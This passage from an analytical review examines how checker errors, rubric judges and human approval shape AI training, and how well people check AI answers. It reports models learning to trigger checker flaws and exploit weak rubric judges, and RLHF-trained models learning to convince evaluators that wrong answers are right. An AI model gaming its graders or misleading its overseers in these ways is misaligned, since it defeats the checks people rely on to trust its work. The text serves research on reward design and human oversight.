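OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark in February 2026, when it audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Training a model with tests like these would sometimes reward bad repairs and penalise good ones.

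A simple calculation shows how training can survive this. Let ρ⁺ be the rate of false acceptances among wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate of false rejections among right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the errors are random and J is above zero, right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training improves the model, but more slowly. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information, and if it is below zero, training makes the model worse. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based checker (J = 0.90), and 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language model acting as the checker (J = 0.50).

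Experiments partly support this. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which made J 0.2, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Rad and colleagues compared checkers with the same J on programming tasks and found that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections.

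Results from Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used, may also be misleading. One experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. If even random rewards can raise a model's score, a higher score is weak evidence that training tolerates bad rewards.

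Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing "python". The model got 0.6% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct checker. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it, presumably because writing "python" then brought an average reward of 0.5 and the model could get more by solving the problems.

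The same thing happens with mistakes that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the checker, and it tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs of the model being trained were just the words "Thought Process:".

An audit before training can easily miss such an error. If one wrong answer in a thousand contains the trigger, the checker wrongly accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers in the audit. But those answers earn full reward, so training makes them more common, and eventually nearly every answer may contain the trigger. Random errors don't build up like this, because they reward a different set of wrong answers each time.

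Whether a model exploits an error also depends on whether it happens to find the trigger. Some models did not learn tricks that others of a similar size learned. In one experiment, tests that wrongly accepted some programs raised the training reward by 8 points but hardly changed performance on new problems, and the false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps. Models can also learn to avoid false rejections. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, one model started answering in Chinese.

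Wrong answer keys can do harm without any trigger. Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with wrong answers the model itself had given, so training rewarded the model for its existing mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths tests was lower by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They concluded that noisy data is "destructive", while the experiments with reversed rewards suggest that an imperfect checker is good enough. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error, so a developer who knows only that a checker is 90% accurate can't tell which result applies.

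### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks, such as replying to a worried patient, have many possible good answers, so a program can't grade a response by comparing it with a single correct text. Developers extend training to such tasks with rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to education, where teachers use rubrics to turn an overall impression into separate criteria that different markers can apply consistently.

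In training, a language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. Suppose a question about paracetamol has three criteria: the answer gives a maximum daily dose (weight 5), mentions liver disease (3), and says when to see a doctor (2). An answer that meets only the first and last earns 7/10. An answer with the wrong maximum dose may earn just as much, unless the criterion states the right dose or the judging model knows it.

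In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how good the judge has to be. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 different judges, then had three expensive models score the results. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, produced on average 95% of the improvement that the best judge did, and grading with it cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the expensive models. Judges that agreed more closely with the expensive models didn't always train better models.

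The paper's title overstates its results. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing how well it had worked, and training with a very weak judge left the smallest Qwen model worse than before. They also say they ran no dedicated test of whether models exploited the judges. The expensive models scored the answers against rubrics too, so the comparison couldn't reveal a problem with the rubrics.

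In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Both judges made similar kinds of errors. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part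 criterion, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The team asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with that judge to the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

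The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on things it should avoid, including errors. It's much easier to list what a good answer mentions than all the ways an answer can be wrong, so the model could score higher by writing more. As training went on, its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. They ran each setup once, and the panel consists of models that may share blind spots with the judges. Still, the same three models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, which is hard to attribute to a weak judge.

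In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. With a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed steadily, but the model's stories didn't consistently win more comparisons with the original model's. In their remedy, a model judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and every 100 steps the training program adds a new criterion, which receives half the total weight. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and in 70.5% of comparisons human readers preferred its stories to the original model's. A model can therefore improve under a model judge, at least for a while, but the developer has to measure the improvement with something other than the training reward.

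### Errors that people miss

A person can also supply the reward, and the model can then learn to exploit that person's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on human approval. The models became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right, without getting more answers right. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after it was trained on feedback, 48% more than before. But in a test based on a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

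In both cases, the reward came from approval, so a convincing error earned as much as a correct answer. A checker with a reliable answer key removes that incentive because it rejects wrong answers, however convincing. One might therefore expect RLVR not to have this effect on people.

The errors that remain may still be harder to notice. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, tested this with models that answer questions about pictures. To measure how easily people notice false claims about a picture, they first gave five volunteers 20 seconds to judge each one. They called an error obvious if at least four volunteers judged it correctly. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For example, describing a cloudy sky as cloudless is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden when the picture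 barely shows its material is an elusive one.

They then trained a model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, by rewarding only correct answers, and it improved on both kinds of question. Ten people then examined 100 false sentences from each version's picture descriptions, without knowing which version had written them. They spotted 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the trained model's.

This can happen without the model learning to deceive anyone. Its error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious errors, and from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones. If there were equal numbers of both types of question, elusive errors would rise from 59% to 69% of all its errors, because training removed more of the obvious ones. A user of the trained model would encounter fewer errors of both kinds, but would be less likely to spot a given error.

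The evidence for the drop is limited. With 100 sentences from each version, each detection rate could easily be off by five points or more, so a fall of ten points might be partly due to chance. The human test also covered only one model.

To remedy this, Pang and colleagues penalise errors more where people check badly. If a is the share of volunteers who judged an item correctly, a wrong answer on it gets an extra penalty of c × (1 − a), where c is a multiplier. This penalty is the k of the guessing calculation, set separately for each question. With c = 1, the extra penalty is 0 for an error that everybody spots and 0.8 for one that only one volunteer in five spots. The training program raises c when the model makes too many hard-to-spot errors and lowers c when the model makes few.

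With this penalty, the model's accuracy on the elusive questions rose from 56.8% to 65.1%, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Two other models also improved on the elusive questions. In the human test, people spotted 77.2% of the remaining errors, a higher share than for the original model. By the same calculation as before, elusive errors would still make up about 66% of the total, also more than for the original model, so the mix of errors doesn't explain why people spotted a higher share. The penalty may have changed which errors the model makes within each group, or the small human test may have overstated the gain.

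The remedy is promising, but every question it covers needs a correct answer and a measure of how badly people check answers to it. Somebody had to establish what the picture of the boat shows before the training program could penalise "wooden". The measure of difficulty also comes from volunteers who had 20 seconds. People with more time, or with other ways to find out what the boat is made of, might miss different errors.

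## How well people check what is left to them

Outside the laboratory, people who check an assistant's answer usually have more than 20 seconds, and the assistant often gives them an explanation or a list of sources. Explanations have mostly done less than researchers hoped to reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In some experiments they increased it, because people trusted an answer more when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good.

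Fok and Weld argue that this happens because an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Most explanations in these experiments instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list the facts that influenced it most, such as age and previous arrests. This list doesn't show a judge whether the defendant will reoffend. According to Fok and Weld, people who find such a list sensible may just become more confident, and people who find it strange often explain the strangeness away. A more accurate description of the AI's reasoning doesn't help much, since the reasoning can be wrong.

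Their main example of a useful explanation is a highlighted path through a maze, which a person can easily check. Suppose an AI draws a valid path for 60% of mazes, and a person working alone solves 70%. The person follows each path, accepts the valid ones, and solves the remaining mazes alone. If those mazes are no harder for people than the others, the person solves 70% of them, for a total of 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88%. An AI that is worse than the person at solving mazes can therefore still help, as long as its mistakes are easy to spot.

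Fok and Weld ask whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. An improvement over the person alone proves little. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, anything that makes the person agree with the AI more often will probably raise their score, even if they have stopped thinking about the answers.

They applied this standard to 29 results from 25 papers.

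| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did person and AI together beat either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes |
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence |

Fok and Weld classed five of 29 results as allowing verification, and those five are exactly the successes they credit to explanations. Chance can't plausibly explain the match, because there are 118,755 ways to choose five results out of 29.

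However, Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, from papers that report the outcomes. They say verifiability is a matter of degree, so they had some room for judgement. In two of the papers, for instance, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld decided that a written rationale in one paper didn't allow verification and that an interactive one in the other did. The written rationale had failed and the interactive one had succeeded. Their classification may well be right, because a person can question an interactive assistant about its answer, but somebody who didn't know the results might have put both in the same class. Nobody seems to have asked independent raters to repeat the classification.

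The tasks also differ. Four of the five successes come from answering questions and the fifth from mazes, while about half of the other results come from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or what an apartment will sell for. The input to a prediction doesn't determine the answer, so no explanation could let a reviewer verify it. Fok and Weld accept this, and say that most tasks are hard to verify whatever the explanation. The table may therefore reflect which tasks people can check more than which explanations help.

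The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence for the thesis because they compare people doing the same kind of task. Participants worked through mazes with an AI's suggestions, and the explanation highlighted the suggested path. Overreliance fell as checking became easier. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because everything needed to check the suggestion is on the screen.

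The studies in the table also predate current assistants, which write fluent arguments for their answers. Si and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in 2024 by asking people to judge whether claims were true. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people who used ChatGPT finished faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

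Two groups of readers can have the same average accuracy despite this difference. Suppose the chatbot's explanations are right for 80% of claims, and people who read them judge 90% of those claims correctly but only 30% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 78%, the same as for people who read passages and judge 78% of both kinds correctly. The people who read explanations save time but are much more likely to accept the chatbot's mistakes. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because an explanation that only gives reasons for a verdict leaves readers little to check the verdict against.

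### What people do and what they say they do

An explanation or a source can help only people who look at it. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems to answer questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judge whether each answer was accurate. Nobody told the students to look at the references. Hover and click rates for the references were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied with the answers, mostly rating them above 4 out of 5.

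How much checking these percentages represent depends on whether they are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students clicked on 12% of all references, they opened about one per answer, which is a fair amount of checking. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened none in the other 88%.

Surveys give a very different impression. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-check AI outputs against outside sources, most often Google. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States. Only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers, and only 14 said they always do.

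Both kinds of result could be accurate, because a survey like Oyemike's measures how many people check, while a record of clicks measures how often they do. Someone who asks an assistant 100 questions a month and looks up ten of the answers would be a cross-checker in the survey, but a log would show them checking 10% of answers. Oyemike and colleagues counted anyone who named at least one outside source, however rarely they used it. They also warn that people may overstate careful habits. They recruited respondents through social media and professional networks, and 95% were under 35, so their figure doesn't describe AI users in general.

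The click study had only twelve students, and they had little reason to care whether they were right about leaves. More importantly, they could have checked an answer with a search engine in another tab, which wouldn't appear as a click on a reference.

Yazan and colleagues also measured that kind of checking. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could use any source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Sixty-three people never visited a page other than an AI tool or AI summary, 54 visited at least one for some questions, and 82 did so for all six. Only 1% of these non-AI pages came from links the chatbot supplied, so a study that recorded only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of the checking.

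When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of these people described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the logs, 54 visited non-AI pages for some questions but not others. The comparison is rough, and some of the difference may come from people who checked with another AI tool. People were no more likely to visit a non-AI page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so if they were relying on a feeling that something was off, it didn't help them find the errors. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit non-AI pages.

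These rates are probably higher than in everyday life. A web search button appeared beside every question, participants knew about the tracking, and most people who started the survey dropped out rather than install the extension.

Visiting more non-AI pages had no detectable relation to accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be largely because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The answer key listed Colombia, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Someone who looked this up could become more confident in the wrong answer. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions.

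People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. This may be a difference between people rather than an effect of the tools, because the same person did no better on questions where they used more tools.

So Fok and Weld's condition seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Even when people can check an answer, many don't, and others check it against a source that is wrong.

### Confidence labels, sources and tone

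People can't check every answer, so designers have tried to show them which ones deserve a closer look. Warren and colleagues tested several displays meant to do this on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering, correctly or incorrectly, a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

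Warren and colleagues assigned displays of high and low confidence at random, so the displays did not indicate whether the answer was right. The table shows how people who saw some indication of confidence rated the accuracy of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |
| Marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

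A meaningless label therefore changed people's ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did. Both effects were small. People were very bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the wrong plant advice was to water a snake plant every day and the wrong drug dose started at 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

The experiment measured first impressions more than checking, because participants couldn't open a source or search the web from a screenshot, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. It was also a weak test of source displays, which are mainly meant to let people open the sources. The type of display made little difference. Source icons and simple confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages did, but often no more than showing nothing.

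These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is unsurprising, because someone who already knows the correct answer doesn't need a confidence label, and it gives little reassurance about users who never find out. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.5 when it was right.

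People may also interpret confidence figures differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If many users think this way, a confidence label will discourage checking even when the developer intended it only as an estimate.

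A chatbot's tone may also affect how well people check its answers. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer, after adjusting for differences such as trust.

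Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect of warmth on agreement was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). The simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree with a chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. This is still a problem when the chatbot is wrong, but it isn't evidence that warmth makes people especially likely to accept wrong answers. The warm tone also didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. With four options to choose from, somebody who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

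### Checks that need the skill of doing the task

One of the questions Warren and colleagues used can be checked very quickly. A force of 4 newtons pushes a 2 kg block on a frictionless surface, and the wrong answer gives an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. Force is mass times acceleration, so that would take 2 × 8 = 16 newtons, not 4. But the gap between people's ratings of the right and wrong answers was not detectably larger for this question than for the questions about the plant and the drug. Many people had probably forgotten the formula, and the wrong answer stated a false version of it.

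Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on teaching university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer cheaply, without redoing the work. Suppose an assistant is asked to solve

y′ = 2y, with y(0) = 3,

where y′ is the rate at which y changes with x. It answers y = 3e²ˣ. A student can differentiate this to get 6e²ˣ, which is twice y, and put in x = 0 to get 3. Both conditions hold, so the answer is right, and the student didn't need to know how to solve the equation.

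Some of Osano's other examples are only partial checks. Confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1 catches an answer of 1.4, but not an answer of 0.3 where the right one is 0.4. Multiplying a matrix by a vector can confirm a claimed eigenvalue by showing that the matrix scales the vector by that amount, but it doesn't show that the assistant has found all the eigenvalues.

An unbounded check needs nearly the same competence as doing the work. Osano's example is the choice between two models of population growth, exponential (N′ = rN) and logistic (N′ = rN(1 − N/K)), where N is the size of the population, r is the initial growth rate and K is the largest population the environment can support. A student can check the solution of either equation by substitution, but this doesn't show which equation fits the population. While N is 1% of K, the two growth rates differ by 1%, so early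 measurements may fit both models equally well. To choose between them, the student has to know what will eventually limit the population.

That choice depends on outside facts, but a check can be unbounded even when the input determines the answer. The proof and the rules of logic determine whether a step in a proof is valid, yet undergraduates often can't tell. Osano cites work by Selden and Selden (2003), who found that students asked to judge purported proofs could be inaccurate and sometimes relied on formatting and symbols instead of the logic. A proof assistant can make this check bounded if somebody has translated the proof faithfully, but there is no equivalent tool for deciding whether a model suits a population.

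### Whether people who rely on AI learn to check it

If checking takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, checkers have to acquire that skill somewhere. Osano argues that they have mostly acquired it by doing the work themselves. A student learns what a valid proof looks like partly by writing bad ones. If an assistant writes the proofs from the start, the student may never learn to check them, even though checking is the job left to people.

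The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. When the routine parts of a job are automated, the operator still has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but no longer gets the practice that maintains those skills. Her argument concerns trained people losing a skill, whereas the worry about students is that they will never gain it.

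The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice than students who never had it, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not lower exam scores. However, the exam tested problem-solving, so it is evidence about students' ability to check only if checking needs the same skill.

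Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested checking directly. In their experiment, 961 people judged the truth of claims under one of four conditions:

- *Summary*: an AI system gave a verdict with supporting evidence.
- *Exploratory*: the system guided people through the evidence but gave no verdict.
- *Self-search*: people received advice on how to check, then did all the searching themselves.
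- *Random news*: people read unrelated news and checked nothing.

Both kinds of AI help produced the largest immediate gains, about one standard deviation more than reading unrelated news. Ten days later, everyone judged claims without the system. On new claims, the two AI groups did no better than people who had read unrelated news, while the self-search group kept a large advantage.

This suggests that people don't learn to check by watching an AI do it, even when it leaves the verdict to them. It doesn't show that AI help damages a skill people already have, because the AI groups did no worse than the news group. The advantage of searching alone is also less certain than it looks, because Churina and colleagues added the self-search group in a later phase and didn't randomly assign participants between it and the other groups. The participants may therefore have differed in other ways.

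They also cite a study by Rani and colleagues that did find a decline. People were immediately better at judging whether news stories were true after discussing them with a persuasive AI, but four weeks later their unassisted judgement had got worse, mainly for fake stories. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited completed the study.

Calculators are the usual counterexample. Teachers feared that students who used them would lose their grasp of numbers, but this mostly didn't happen. Osano replies that calculators were safe because students learned basic arithmetic first, and because a calculator can't choose a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn everything above arithmetic. A calculator is also reliable at what it does, while an AI assistant can be fluently wrong about any part of the task. These differences make the calculator a poor guide to what will happen with AI, but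 they don't show that the outcome will be bad.

A stronger objection is that people can learn a skill without practising it unaided. One tradition in educational psychology holds that beginners learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with problems, and an assistant can supply as many worked solutions as a student wants and answer questions about each step. Osano accepts that this can work if students explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems on their own. However, a complete and fluent solution makes it easy to skip both. Osano leaves open whether students need to do the work first or whether universities have just taught mathematics that way.

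Using AI may also teach people something about its mistakes. In the data from Yazan and colleagues, frequent chatbot users rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms and concepts, and people who gave themselves higher ratings were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. But frequent users also trusted chatbots more, and people with more trust were less likely to find the right answer, by about the same amount. These are correlations from a single experiment, so they can't show whether using chatbots increases familiarity or trust.

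Osano proposes that students delegate only the kinds of work they have shown they can check. Students can't reliably judge for themselves which kinds those are, because studies find only a weak correlation between how well students think they understand technical material and how well they actually understand it. A teacher would have to test them, for example by asking them to find the errors in an assistant's solution.

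## Who pays for the checking

People who are able to check an answer may still decide that it isn't worth their time. A small model shows what the decision depends on. All costs are in minutes of work:

- v is the cost of checking the answer.
- p is the probability that the answer is wrong.
- d is the probability that a check finds the error if there is one.
- r is the cost of repairing an error that the check finds.
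- L is the loss from an error that nobody finds.

Using answers unchecked costs pL on average. Someone who checks pays v every time, repairs an error with probability pd and misses one with probability p(1 − d), so the average cost is

v + pdr + p(1 − d)L.

Checking is therefore cheaper when

v < pd(L − r).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and an assistant does it in no time but gets it wrong once in ten (p = 0.1). A check finds 80% of the errors, a repair takes 30 minutes, and a missed error wastes 400 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.8 × (400 − 30) = 29.6 minutes.

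| Situation | Cost unchecked | Cost checked |
|---|---|---|
| The check takes 10 minutes | 40 | 20.4 |
| The check takes 50 minutes | 40 | 60.4 |
| The check takes 10 minutes, and the worker bears only 100 of the loss | 10 | 14.4 |

In the second row, the answer depends on outside facts that someone has to look up, so using the assistant and checking its answers costs slightly more than doing the task by hand. Using the answers unchecked costs the least, but one in ten is wrong.

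The third row counts only the worker's losses. The worker would check only if checking took less than 0.08 × 70 = 5.6 minutes, so they skip a 10-minute check that would save 19.6 minutes overall. If the worker checked, the employer, who bears the other 300 minutes of the loss, would save 24 minutes, and the worker would lose 4.4. A reward worth between 4.4 and 24 minutes would leave both better off, provided the employer can tell whether the worker checked.

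A more accurate assistant also makes checking less worthwhile. If only 2% of its answers are wrong, a check has to take less than 5.9 minutes to be worthwhile, even for someone who bears the whole loss. That person would therefore skip a 10-minute check, and 2% of answers would go out with an unnoticed error. The same share got past the 10-minute check when the assistant was wrong 10% of the time, so the better assistant saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach other people.

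### When worker and employer want different things

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a fuller version of this choice. A worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Each extra bit of checking effort finds fewer additional errors than the last and costs more. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, and may get it wrong too. The paper's condition for checking has the same form as v < pd(L − r), except that r is the cost of redoing the whole task, and L is multiplied by the probability that the redone work is right.

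In this model, every worker either works by hand, delegates to AI without checking, or delegates and checks. A tiny difference in ability can change which of these a worker does. AI makes workers who are good at finding its errors more valuable to their employer, and can make others less valuable, even though everybody acts rationally.

The values that Huang and colleagues use for illustration show how this can happen. The worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6, while for the employer the figures are 14 and 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Take a worker who can't spot the AI's errors at all, and for whom doing the task costs 1:

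- By hand, the worker's average payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. The employer gets 7.2.
- With the AI, the worker gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so this worker does the task by hand.
- If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives the worker 3.8. The worker now delegates, and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2.

The improvement hurts the employer because the AI is still less accurate than the worker, and the worker bears too little of the difference to care. If the AI were also 75% accurate, the employer would get 7.5 and the problem would disappear, at least for this worker.

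Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 cases, the AI alone on 14, and the clinician with the AI on 15, in about a third less time. This looks like delegation with weak checking, but the differences are only two or three cases, and the exercise is not meant to test the model.

### An economy short of checkers

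Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to a whole economy. In their model, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. People verify the result only if this costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is

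w × t / S,

where t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the pay that such experience commands. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Experienced people can judge sooner, but if someone with twice the experience earns three times as much, their check costs 50% more.

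Catalini and colleagues conclude that machines will be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and that firms will use the unchecked work anyway because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the harm. Like Osano, they worry about where future checkers will come from, because AI is taking over the work of junior staff. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions an early sign of this, a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure doesn't show whether anyone's ability to check has declined.

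The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. First, Catalini and colleagues count only verified machine work as productive and treat the rest as waste or risk. In the example with the 50-minute check, however, unchecked use takes 40 minutes and working by hand takes 60, so the assistant saves 20 minutes although nobody checks it. Second, they stop counting a check as verification once it becomes a measurement, such as a software test. Verification then includes, by definition, only the checking that machines can't yet do, so it is not surprising that it stays scarce.

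Their measure of the danger can also mislead. They subtract the share of tasks that people can afford to check from the share that machines can cheaply do. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, yet people might be able to check only a third of what the machines do. Their separate measure of tasks that meet both conditions avoids this problem.

Models like these leave out a lot. The small model at the start of this section assumes that people make no mistakes when they work by hand. If they get 5% of tasks wrong, the expected total for working by hand is 60 + 0.05 × 400 = 80 minutes, and even the 50-minute check becomes worthwhile. The model also leaves out false rejections. It doesn't include what a reviewer learns about how a colleague did the work, which can make a review useful even when it finds no errors. Perhaps most importantly, it treats d as fixed, but a person with twice as much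 to check may find a smaller share of the errors.

### A company that doubled its output

*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) calls the effort of reviewing, repairing and integrating AI-written software the "oversight burden", and argues that it can exceed the time AI saves. The paper draws on eight sources, seven by practitioners, and has no measurements of its own. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, having followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

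In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

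| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares cover the same periods as the totals, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed ended up about equal to the company's earlier total (32% of 3.1 is 0.99). People were still reviewing more than before, with written human comments on about two thirds more pull requests, but the total number of pull requests rose much faster.

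Checking did not cancel out the gain in output here, partly because people checked a smaller share of the work. Output doubled even though pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may not have been finding much, or the AI reviewers may have found the same things. Errors may also be building up unnoticed, since these measures miss outages, defects that nobody has traced and code that will be hard to maintain. The study's data can't show which of these explanations is right.

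It's also uncertain how much of the extra output was due to AI. The main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%, but two stricter methods put the increase at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending on AI tools. The gain was about 12% in its older code, which was not significant, compared with 44% in newer code. This difference may help explain why an earlier trial, which He and colleagues cite, found that experienced open-source developers working on mature projects were 19% slower with AI.

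### Costs passed to strangers

At this company, the same employer benefits from faster writing and pays for the extra reviewing, so it can hire more reviewers or ask for fewer changes. Neither is possible when the person who generates the work and the person who checks it have no employer in common.

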